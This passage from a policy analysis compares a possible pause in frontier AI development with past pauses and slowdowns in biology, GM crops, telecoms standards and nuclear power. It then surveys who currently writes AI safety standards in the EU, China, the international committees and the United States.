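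Some guidance came out during the year, including advice from the World Health Organization that laboratories unable to control the risks should not do the research. But there was no independent assessment of whether the benefits justified those risks, and for that reason Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible." Nobody had asked an outside body to make that assessment, and the researchers and their funders had dominated the discussion.

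The second pause began in October 2014, after American government laboratories had accidents with anthrax and a deadly flu virus. The White House announced that it would stop funding some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. According to the US health department's guide, *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), the pause covered experiments likely to make influenza or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. It did not cover computer modelling, work on isolated genes or most tests of natural viruses. Agencies could make exceptions for work that public health or national security urgently required.

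Even so, the pause stopped some protective research. MERS does not make mice ill, so scientists could not use mice to test drugs against it unless they first altered the virus. The pause covered that work because the rule applied to changes that made the virus more harmful in any mammal, as WFDD explains. In KCUR's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014), Kanta Subbarao of the NIH protested that the pause would end her attempt to develop such a test during a MERS outbreak. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, was ordered to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses, although HHS said the next month that surveillance should generally continue.

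The exceptions corrected part of this. Of the 21 projects the pause ultimately affected, 10 received exceptions over the following years, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. They included work on adapting MERS to mice, as BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses* reports. NIH director Francis Collins thought the other 11 were "probably obsolete" by the time the pause ended. With so few projects involved, any effect on America's position in virology as a whole would be hard to detect.

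Scientists could also do safer work on the same question. Kawaoka's team spent the pause looking for changes in a flu protein that help the virus adapt to mammals, using a system with no live virus. It planned to test those changes on actual viruses afterwards. Alignment researchers do something similar when they study small open-weight models, and their work has the same limit, because somebody must eventually check the results on the dangerous virus or model itself.

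This time the government gave its biosecurity advisory board the job of assessing the risks. The board commissioned a 1,000-page study of risks and benefits and made its recommendations in 2016. In December 2017 the health department adopted a framework for deciding which experiments to fund, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. A multidisciplinary panel now had to review a risky proposal before the department would fund it. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), the framework covers any germ that could cause a pandemic and that researchers propose to make more dangerous. It replaced a framework that dealt only with H5N1.

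CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes eight criteria, including sound science, a capable laboratory and no safer method that would work equally well. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, considered the framework a small step forward. He pointed out that a scientist could always meet the safer-method criterion by asking a question so narrow that only the dangerous experiment would answer it. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have liked to see the reviews working before the pause ended.

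Samuel Stanley, who chaired the advisory board, said that closer scrutiny could strengthen safety culture in laboratories, but he feared that the pause had delayed vital research, according to The Independent's *US lifts ban on deadly virus experiments despite security risks*.

Both virus pauses lasted far longer than planned. If a six-month American pause in AI overran in the same proportion as the gain-of-function pause, it would last 19 months, well beyond the year or so that the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up. The government had tied the end of the gain-of-function pause to a new policy, which took three years. A pause with a fixed end date would better protect the American lead, but it might end before anyone had finished the rules.

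### How far the comparison with AI holds

Biologists faced few rivals, since only a handful of laboratories could work with human embryonic stem cells in 2001 and few countries did H5N1 transmission research. Flu researchers could arrange a pause with a letter signed by 40 people. In stem cells, the United States had more than four times the output of the next country, so it could lose several years of growth and still rank first. By contrast, American AI developers lead Chinese ones by months, and often lead one another by less.

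Governments also paid for much of the biology, so the White House could stop gain-of-function projects by withholding grants, without a new law or inspectors. Frontier AI companies get their money from customers and investors, so a government would have to forbid their work to stop it. A funding limit achieves little once others are willing to pay. Private donors and companies, for example, matched federal spending on human embryonic stem cells within a few years. Investors put far more into AI than donors ever put into stem cells.

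The scientists who paused had little income to lose. At the time of Asilomar, recombinant DNA had no practical application, and products such as genetically modified crops came much later. Flu researchers gave up publications and grants. An AI company that pauses risks losing customers, which gives it a strong reason to resume early. The virus pauses lasted longer than planned partly because nobody involved was under that pressure.

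These differences matter less for managing a pause. Regardless of competition, a rule that defines forbidden work by its results will also block some protective research, as happened with the MERS mice, so somebody needs the authority to make exceptions quickly. Safety research also needs its own staff and mandate. Flu researchers stopped for a year without producing an independent risk assessment, and the government got one only by commissioning it.

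The comparison between biology and AI is weakest on recovery from a pause. When biologists returned to work, their rivals had more results but did research no faster than before. In AI, a rival could use the better models it built during a pause to speed up its research. American stem cell research took until about 2007 to recover from a decline that began in 2001. An AI developer that fell behind for that long would have to catch up with rivals whose research had been getting faster throughout.

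## Who wrote the standards after one country slowed or withdrew

Scientists who paused recombinant DNA research later wrote its first safety rules, but none of their rivals had continued the research during the pause. Three other cases are closer to a unilateral pause. From 1998 to 2004, the European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops, while interest in them grew elsewhere. In 2019, American restrictions on Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, led American companies to withdraw from some work on technical standards. American reactor construction slowed from the late 1970s, while other countries kept building and exporting nuclear plants.

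These cases are loose parallels for AI, because nobody in them stopped developing a technology so that safety research could catch up. But they help show whether a country that loses part of its industry also loses its experts and its influence over the rules.

### Three routes by which a standard spreads

Some standards spread because a formal body agrees on them. A company or national delegation proposes a technical solution, engineers from other members criticise and revise it, and the body adopts a text once enough members accept it. Manufacturers then follow the text so that their products work together. ISO and IEC, two of the largest such bodies, bring together national standards organisations, while IEEE's participants are disproportionately American, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

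In a standards body, influence goes to those who attend and bring good proposals. Companies have a commercial reason to do both. According to ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, they try to get their own patented technology into a standard to recover their research spending. A country that paused development would keep its engineers and existing patents, so it should lose little influence at first. It would lose more if its companies stopped paying for engineers to attend, ran out of new results to propose, or could not legally take part.

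A standard can also spread because a large market requires it. Bradford, in *The Brussels Effect*, argues that the EU influences foreign rules in this way across many areas of law. The process has four steps:

1. A government with many consumers sets a strict rule for products sold in its market.
2. Foreign companies comply because they do not want to lose those consumers.
3. They apply the rule to everything they make if this costs less than producing separate versions.
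4. Other governments write similar rules into their own law.

Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* explains that this works without a treaty or the threat of sanctions. The third step depends on cost. Suppose a company sells 100 units in the strict market and 200 elsewhere, and complying costs $1 a unit. Applying the rule everywhere costs $300, while applying it only in the strict market costs $100 plus the expense of running a second version. The company therefore applies the rule everywhere if the second version would cost more than $200, and otherwise splits its production.

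According to Revue Européenne du Droit, a government that wants to influence standards through its large market also needs capable regulators and the political will to make strict rules, and it has to regulate something that cannot easily move. Consumers generally stay where they are, but capital can go elsewhere, so a ban on data centres, which targets investment, would give a country little influence this way. A safety test for every AI model sold in the country would give it more, whether or not its own companies were training new models.

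The third route is imitation. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) describes how companies create de facto standards when their products become popular and then dominant. Customers learn to use the leading product, suppliers make things that fit it, and rivals copy its features and sometimes its safeguards. A pause should weaken this route the most, because the product that others copied gradually falls behind. The loss may be slower if switching is expensive for existing customers.

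| Route | Source of influence | Expected effect of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus in a formal body | Attendance and technical proposals | Small, unless experts stop taking part |
| Access to a large market | Consumers whom foreign companies want to reach | Small, if the country keeps buying |
| Imitation of the leading product | A product that others want to use or copy | Large, and growing as the product ages |

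### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The EU never formally adopted its moratorium on GM crops. After the last approvals in 1998, environment ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed in June 1999 to suspend all applications until the EU had stricter laws on safety, labelling and traceability. The moratorium ended on 19 May 2004, when the European Commission approved a pest-resistant sweet corn, as Scott reported in *Euro GM moratorium ends*.

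The moratorium applied to selling new GM crops, so companies could still do research, but they did much less of it. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, counted the notifications that anyone planning a field trial had to submit. The number fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, to 61. Nature Biotechnology's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* gives a 1998 peak of 254 and an estimate of 33 for 2002. Developing a GM crop takes eight to 12 years, and field trials are a long and expensive part of it. Companies had little reason to pay for them when they could not expect permission to sell the crop.

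Researchers in the United States submitted 900 to 1,100 notifications a year over the same period. The American system required a new one every year, whereas a European notification covered 2.6 years on average. Multiplying the 61 European notifications by 2.6 gives about 160, still far below the American figure.

The moratorium was probably not the only cause. In a survey for the European Commission, 61% of private companies and 39% of universities and research institutes said they had cancelled GM projects, the NZ Herald reported. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* gives unclear law as the survey's main explanation for the fall in trials, but only about 22% of respondents gave it as their main reason for cancelling research. Many European consumers also rejected GM food. Environment Daily's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004) reports that the decline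 continued in most member states even after the EU had agreed on new rules, and also mentions fears of malicious destruction.

The loss of expertise is harder to measure than the loss of trials. Lheureux and Menrad cite an analysis of publications that found European research output in plant biotechnology was falling. They had already seen companies relocating, and they expected large companies to keep moving research abroad, young scientists to leave for the United States, and small companies not to return to the field.

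The fall was steepest in the later stages of research. About 11% of European laboratory projects on GM organisms concerned plants that would produce drugs or other health-related compounds, but the EU received only 16 notifications for field trials of such plants in a decade. The United States issued 198 permits or acknowledgements for such trials over a similar period, so Americans gained more experience of growing the plants outdoors.

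Scientists also use field trials to check new crops for risks to health and the environment, such as their genes spreading to other plants. The EU was therefore losing a source of safety evidence while it wrote stricter safety rules. A ban on selling new AI models could have a similar effect if companies responded by cutting the tests they do before release.

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's moratorium on biotech approvals at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Congressional Research Service (2007) reported an estimate that the moratorium cost American corn growers about $300 million a year in exports. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, which the EU had denied. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel ruled that the EU had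 unduly delayed decisions on 24 of the 27 products in the complaint. It also ruled that bans by individual member states lacked adequate risk assessments.

The ruling was narrow, and Europe largely kept its approach to regulation despite losing the case. The panel objected to delay and to bans without proper assessments, but it did not forbid the EU to require strict approval of GM crops. It imposed no sanctions, and four years later GM food was still scarce in European shops, as Lieberman and Zito point out in *Contested Frames*. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, but both sides agreed to suspend the arbitration a month later.

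Other countries had meanwhile adopted similar rules. Gruère, Carter and Farzin (2004), in *Explaining International Differences in Genetically Modified Food Labeling Regulations*, compared 108 countries and found that more than 40 had labelling policies. They differed a great deal in how much GM material a food could contain without a label:

| Country | Labelling policy in 2004 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Mandatory above 0.9% |
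| Australia, New Zealand, Brazil and China | Mandatory above 1% |
| South Korea | Mandatory above 3%, for the top five ingredients |
| Japan | Mandatory above 5%, for the top three ingredients |
| United States and Canada | Voluntary |

European countries outside the EU tended to follow EU policy, and several expected to join the EU soon. Some Asian countries followed Japan instead. Countries that grew GM crops tended to have weaker rules, but Brazil, which exported a lot of food to the EU, chose a threshold close to the European one. *64 countries around the world label GE food* (Kingston, 2013) later reported a campaign group's count of countries with labelling.

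Countries also differed in how they approved GM crops. The EU applied the precautionary principle, which lets regulators restrict a product before anyone has proved it harmful. The United States treated a GM crop much like an ordinary one if the two were substantially equivalent. *International trade and endogenous standards* (Vigani, Raimondi and Olper, 2012) scored 60 countries' laws from 0 to 1, with higher scores for stricter rules on approval, risk assessment, labelling and three other subjects. The United States scored 0.35 and the EU averaged 0.69. The study also found that countries with similar rules traded more with each other.

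This fits the market route better than the other two. European companies were not making the leading GM crops, yet foreign governments that wanted to sell food to Europe had reason to follow European rules. *GMO Regulations, International Trade and the Imperialism of Standards* (2010), an earlier version of the study, describes its results as consistent with large importers dictating the rules to developing countries.

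But the third step of Bradford's process mostly failed. American farmers did not give up GM crops to satisfy Europe, and food companies avoided GM ingredients in Europe and Japan while using them elsewhere. Countries split into two groups with different rules, and exporters had to deal with both. AI companies could likewise give a model different safeguards in different countries. They would find it harder to limit a rule about training to one market, because training a separate frontier model for each would be extremely expensive.

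The moratorium may have had little to do with Europe's influence. Japan kept importing GM crops and still influenced its neighbours, which suggests that the size of the import market mattered more. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, American officials told the WTO panel that the moratorium had contributed to decisions by developing countries to restrict trade in GM products and impede research. But the United States was arguing its own case, and the European market would have mattered to exporters with or without a moratorium.

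Countries may also have adopted strict rules for domestic reasons. Vigani and Olper (2013), in *GMO standards, endogenous policy and the market for information*, found that the structure of a country's farming, its political institutions and especially its media market helped explain how strict its GMO standards were. Producers can also gain from restrictions. Gruère and colleagues cite a simulation in which European producers benefited from the moratorium because it limited foreign competition. Similar domestic pressures could therefore have produced the moratorium in Europe and labelling laws abroad, without one causing the other.

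### American engineers and Huawei

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so companies needed a licence to give it American technology. Nobody had banned American companies from standards bodies, but Linux Today's *U.S. Moves Towards Resolving Permitting US Companies to Collaborate with Huawei* explains that engineers who develop a standard have to disclose technology to one another, and Huawei was a member of many of the bodies where they met.

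The department at first made an exception for work on 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks. It removed the exception in August 2019, saying its existing rules were sufficient, according to ANSI (2019), which coordinates American participation in standards. Those rules treated published information more leniently, so whether an engineer was allowed to speak at a meeting could depend on how open the meeting was. Many standards come from consortia, groups of companies that follow rules similar to those of accredited bodies but are not accredited. RCR Wireless News' *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* (2019) reports that several consortia asked the department in June 2019 whether their work was open enough.

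Dave and Prentice (2019) reported in *Some big tech firms cut employees' access to Huawei, muddying 5G rollout* that Intel, Qualcomm, InterDigital and the South Korean carrier LG Uplus had restricted informal conversations between their employees and Huawei's. An analyst who had attended standards meetings for years said that engineers settled many contentious or very narrow points in such conversations, in hallways and at the back of the room. Signals Research Group's *5G Standards Group Struggles to Balance Tech with Politics* quotes him as saying that this had stopped where Huawei and American companies were involved.

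According to Nextgov's *Former National Security Council Officials Flag Backlash From Commerce Blacklisting Huawei* (2020), by April 2020 American participation was suffering in IEEE and in 3GPP, the partnership that writes standards for mobile networks, while Huawei and other Chinese organisations remained active. The IEEE Communications Society's *U.S. Commerce Dept NO-OP rule allows U.S. companies to work with Huawei* adds that engineers at most American technology companies had stopped engaging. These accounts are good evidence that American engineers held back. They give no figures for lost proposals, votes or committee posts, so they are weak evidence that this changed any standard.

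The department changed its policy on 18 June 2020. Its new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), let companies share technology with Huawei without a licence if they did so to help develop or revise a standard. The rule covered only technology under the lightest export controls. The bureau said that Huawei was still taking part in many international bodies and that American companies needed to work in them so that members would fully consider the companies' proposals. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that the United States would "not cede leadership in global innovation", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

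The exception still left gaps. It applied to bodies that met a government definition based on openness and consensus, and many consortia were not sure they did. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who advises such groups, called it a big improvement that would not help American companies in every case. In comments to the department, he asked for the exception to cover joint testing and sample implementations, which engineers use to find out whether a standard works. He also asked for it to cover every company on the Entity List, since the rule mentioned only Huawei and its affiliates.

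American companies kept their expertise after the listing. The same engineers worked on the same technology, and the companies' main commercial loss was restricted trade with one customer. If they lost influence over standards, it was because they stayed silent. This supports the prediction that a country's influence in a formal body depends on participation and can fall even when its technology remains as strong.

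China's own efforts are the main alternative explanation for any shift in influence. ITIF argued that the restrictions put American companies "in the back seat", but it also described a concerted push by China to expand its role in existing standards bodies and draw companies into Chinese-led ones. The Commerce Department called Huawei's participation "pervasive". So Chinese companies might have gained influence during these years even if American engineers had never held back.

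A pause in AI development would silence people in this way only if the law that created it also restricted what researchers could share. A vague law might still make companies cautious, as companies working on 5G were. The Commerce Department took 13 months to issue its exception, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China in AI. A government planning a pause would do better to protect standards work, including informal consortia and joint testing, from the first day.

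### Nuclear safety after American construction slowed

The nuclear case covers a much longer period. Domestic opposition weakened the American industry from the 1970s. *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, also attributes the decline to falling demand at home, weak government support for exports, and slow, unpredictable construction. Few of these causes resemble a deliberate pause, but the result was similar in that rivals kept building.

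The loss of industry is clear. Nakano (2020) found that Russia accounted for two thirds of the exported nuclear plants then under construction. NEI's *Chinese, Russian Nuclear Exports Threaten US Leadership* reports that two thirds of all reactors being built use Russian or Chinese designs. NEI represents the American nuclear industry, which wants more support for its exports.

The United States also lost some nuclear expertise, and IGCC describes shrinking suppliers and fewer skilled workers. But the country kept operating the reactors it already had, so its operators and regulators kept learning how reactors age and fail. An AI company that stopped training new models would likewise keep learning from its existing ones but gradually lose practice in building new ones.

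Selling a reactor could give a country influence over safety rules because the supplier trains the customer's staff, the customer's regulator has to understand the supplier's design, and the two countries may need each other for as long as the plant operates. Brennan (2025) writes that Russia and China are well placed to establish century-long relationships with their customers, and that a small American market share leaves policymakers with fewer ways to influence decisions about nuclear proliferation. In *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023), the National Academies expect whichever countries dominate the market for advanced reactors to influence customers' norms on safety and security.

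Sales contracts can also carry safety conditions. *The US Shouldn't Abandon the Nuclear Energy Market* (Carless 2020, *Issues in Science and Technology*) warns that countries new to nuclear power may rely on Russia and China because those two offer a quick route with few barriers. It says that customers of American companies have to sign international nuclear safety agreements and accept extra safeguards, while Russia seems willing to waive some of the agreements. If so, a country that stops selling loses a chance to insist on its safety practices, even if everyone still considers them the best.

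American influence in the formal bodies lasted much longer than the building programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency develops international nuclear safety standards, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates export controls. American University's *Regaining American Competitiveness in the Global Nuclear Power Market* credits American leadership for both. Its complaint that American officials still orchestrate nuclear regulatory policy "without a tangible stake in the market" is about lost foreign policy opportunities, but it also implies that the officials kept a leading role decades after construction slowed. Carless similarly treats safety and security as the last area where the United States has some leadership.

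Claims that this influence has moved to Russia and China go beyond the evidence. NEI warns that American norms "could wane". Nakano writes that a competitive industry "was thought to confer" the ability to set and enforce safety standards. Neither identifies an international safety standard that Russia or China rewrote after overtaking the United States in exports. Neither compares the safety rules of countries that bought Russian reactors with those of similar countries that bought American ones, which would be a better test of the claim.

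Finance may also explain Russia's ties to its customers better than the American slowdown does. In Turkey, the Russian state company Rosatom is financing a plant in return for control over the plant's electricity. Russia also takes back spent fuel, which Brennan says makes its exports particularly attractive. American companies might have lost these contracts even if they had kept building at home, because private companies would have struggled to match the terms.

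The nuclear case therefore fits the prediction about formal bodies fairly well, since the United States kept its influence in them without a strong industry. The prediction about imitation is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. It may apply sooner to AI, because a country that buys a reactor depends on the supplier for decades, whereas a company that uses an AI model can often switch to a rival's within days. An American developer that paused for long could lose its customers, and the chance that others would copy its safeguards, much faster than the reactor builders did.

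## Who is writing AI safety standards now

American nuclear experts kept their place in international safety bodies for decades after their country had almost stopped building reactors. AI standards are too new to have a comparable record, but the countries that write the rules already aren't always the ones that build the best models. The United States leads in capability but has no binding federal law on the safety of frontier models, while the EU does.

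| Body or text | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Experts from national standards bodies worldwide | Voluntary |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts from European national standards bodies | Voluntary, but can count as proof of complying with EU law |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts whom the European Commission appointed | Voluntary way to comply with binding law |
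| Chinese national AI standards | Chinese companies, universities and agencies | Mostly voluntary |
| CAISI's tests and guidance | US government | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature | Binding |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | US government and six companies | Voluntary |

### The international committee

ISO and IEC have had a joint committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. ISO lists ANSI, the American standards institute, as the committee's secretariat and Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. An American pause of a few months would not change who holds either position.

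China is also well represented. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), from a project that places a European standards expert in China, counts more than 100 Chinese experts on the committee. They lead two of its five working groups, on data and on computational methods. By December 2025 they had led the writing of six published standards and were leading five more. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists 44 published standards from the committee and 48 in development as of July 2026. Chinese experts have led roughly one in seven of the published standards and one in ten of those in development.

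One of the texts Chinese experts are leading is guidance on the risks of generative AI, although American companies make the best generative models. China's leading role is probably due more to its general policy on standards than to its AI industry. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), China's participation in ISO and IEC has grown dramatically over the past few decades, and it is now the most active country in both. ISO's secretary-general told China Daily, a state newspaper, that about 99% of ISO's technical committees include Chinese experts and that China leads around 10% of them.

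Leading this committee gives a country limited influence over frontier models, because most of the committee's standards deal with other matters, such as terminology, data quality and bias. Its management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should oversee its use of AI, but does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous to develop.

### Europe waits for its own standards

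The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Many of its rules concern high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure or process biometric data. The Act states general requirements and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, submits the standard's reference for publication in the EU's Official Journal. After publication, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

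The Commission gave this work to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI is JTC 21. It left out a third European body, ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. The source for this explanation is *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

American companies take part in JTC 21 anyway, because a company can join the national standards body of each European country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people who said they were involved in the committee, and 55% of them worked for companies or consultancies. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives came from American corporations. All four representatives of Chinese corporations worked for Huawei. One expert said that people from seven countries had raised their hands to express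 very similar opinions, and that they all turned out to have the same manager.

The European Commission, by contrast, cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It was replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission holds no official statistics on the interests that members represent. The two counts may differ partly because some consultants called themselves independent. Corporate Europe Observatory also relied on what people said about themselves online, and company employees may advertise this work more than others do.

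Neither count suggests that seats go to the companies with the best models. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee, while the group identified only one from Google, a far stronger developer of frontier models than IBM. Experience in capability or safety work can still help a company shape a standard. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often starts from an empty page, so companies that already have an internal policy can influence how the standard is framed. A company that paused development could still offer its existing policies.

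JTC 21 fell behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC made an exception to let some AI standards skip the final vote if national members had supported the draft, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. Even so, a draft standard on managing AI risks, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), did not go out for comment until May 2026, three months before the high-risk duties were due to begin.

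In July the EU postponed those duties by 16 months for most high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for those built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

This pause in regulation did not require anyone to stop developing AI, but it is still a useful test of the fear that others will write the rules for a jurisdiction that slows down. ISO's international management standard had been available since 2023. But the Commission had already judged it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, because the standard and the Act differed fundamentally on what risk means and what a management system is for. Europe instead finished its own standard, EN 18286, in July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for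 EU AI Act* gives the adoption date as 12 July).

No foreign standard appears to have replaced the EU's postponed duties. The EU controls access to its market, so a foreign standard gains legal force there only if the EU accepts it. Companies might still adopt American or Chinese practices while they wait, and a few months is too short to rule that out. The postponement also left the Act's rules for the most capable models in place, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a country stopped regulating frontier AI.

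### The European code for frontier models

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* instead of waiting for a standards committee. They finished it in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models. The work took nine months, according to a statement by the chairs reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

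The code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding, so a company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed as of January 2026.

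The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

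Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, which it dates five days later. In the first, the Commission asked developers, reportedly including some of the most advanced, about security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

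The EU can therefore regulate the leading developers without any of them being based there, but it needs people who understand the models. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts will support enforcement and that the AI Office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific adviser.

### How published risk thresholds became law

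One rule in the code began as a practice of American and British developers. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model at each level would need. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with a similar policy in May 2024. The practice started with Anthropic when it was close to the frontier but behind OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was then the strongest model.

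Governments then asked others to do the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable.

The EU code turned this into a detailed procedure. Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework that divides risks into tiers defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the company decides in advance what would count as more dangerous.

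In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which made published frameworks compulsory for the largest frontier developers from January 2026. Each framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it takes account of national and international standards. The requirement on standards gives formal standards committees an indirect influence on frontier developers.

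Judging by their titles, none of the SC 42 or JTC 21 standards in Portail Qualité's list sets thresholds of this kind. The practice reached law in about two years without passing through a formal standards body. Legislators could move faster than a standards committee because they required each company to have thresholds but let it choose most of them. A committee that wanted a common threshold would have to agree on how much capability is too much and how to measure it.

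Leaving the choice to companies also limits what the rule can achieve. California's SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic was therefore free to withdraw its promise to pause. Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy. He takes this as a sign that a company may submit one document to satisfy the law and use another to make its decisions.

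Regulators have begun to add requirements that did not come from frontier companies. The EU GPAI Code of Practice requires signatories to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who provides support and monitoring, and who checks the work. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), a report on how companies should interpret this requirement, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. Experts in those industries could have helped write this requirement without having seen a frontier model.

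Independent audits have made less progress. The code requires outside evaluations of the most advanced models, with some exceptions. SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators goes further than either.

### China's own standards

China's national AI standards committee mirrors SC 42 and has its secretariat at a state standards institute. According to SESEC, about 2,000 people attended the committee's July 2025 meetings, where it reported 43 published standards and 87 in development. By December, the wider national plan included 344 standards, 64 more than in July.

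These totals say little about safety. They include grades of intelligence for televisions, loudspeakers and earphones, and rules for how AI agents connect with one another. Two sets of texts matter more for safety:

- A standard of October 2025 helps organisations assess how well they manage AI risks. It draws on an ISO text for the process but uses its own method of grading risk.
- Three standards of December 2025 cover the requirements, testing and service quality of large models. They support existing Chinese regulations on generative AI. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped to write the first two.

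China has relied less on foreign testing methods as its AI industry has grown. Yang Lei of the state standards institute told the December meeting that Chinese developers used to depend on foreign chips, models and testing methods. With the success of models like DeepSeek's, he said, China was moving towards supplying all of these itself. This supports the view that countries write more of the rules, at least domestically, as their AI capability grows. But China wrote its own tests while its best models were still months behind American ones, so it did not need to take the lead first.

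Chinese experts also care about being first. At the same meeting, engineers from Alibaba Cloud proposed a national standard on generative AI risks, based on the framework of the ISO text that China is leading. Many of those present wanted to publish it before ISO finished, to give China a first-mover advantage in its domestic industry. The Alibaba expert said that the ISO text's technical specifications would probably need substantial changes to suit China. If so, even the country that leads an international standard may not adopt it, which limits how much any country could gain by taking over a committee during a rival's pause.

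China nevertheless wants influence abroad. ANSI (2025) reports that the government's action plan for global AI governance calls for dialogue among national standards bodies and greater use of ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. According to SESEC (2026), Chinese standards officials and companies concluded at a more recent meeting that standards had become critical for access to foreign markets.

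China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the document closest to the concerns behind a pause. A cybersecurity standards committee issued the first version in September 2024, and a second followed a year later with more attention to loss of human control. The framework is guidance with no legal force of its own, but it shows that Chinese institutions can write about the risks of very advanced AI before Chinese companies have built the most advanced models.

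### The American route

American rules come from several places. CAISI, the federal body that tested GLM-5.2, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It can test models and recommend practices, but it cannot order companies to follow them. In June 2025, the government gave CAISI its present name and told it to work with NIST to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

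NIST can pursue this without new models. In its pilot of "zero drafts", it gathers comments and prepares a text before a formal standards body begins its own process (ANSI, 2026). This should help the body reach agreement sooner, and it makes an American draft available when the discussion starts. NIST staff could keep writing such drafts while American companies paused.

The binding rules come from states. After California passed SB 53, New York and Illinois adopted their own frontier AI laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The White House Accord, by contrast, is voluntary.

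In his November essay, Amodei outlined a possible law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. They test the models and undergo audits.
3. They admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.
5. Government and industry pace the frontier of AI.

The first two largely extend what California and the EU already require, and the accord supports steps similar to the third. The last two would be new, and they would be hard to draft without the companies' help because outsiders cannot easily see how much a new model speeds up internal research.

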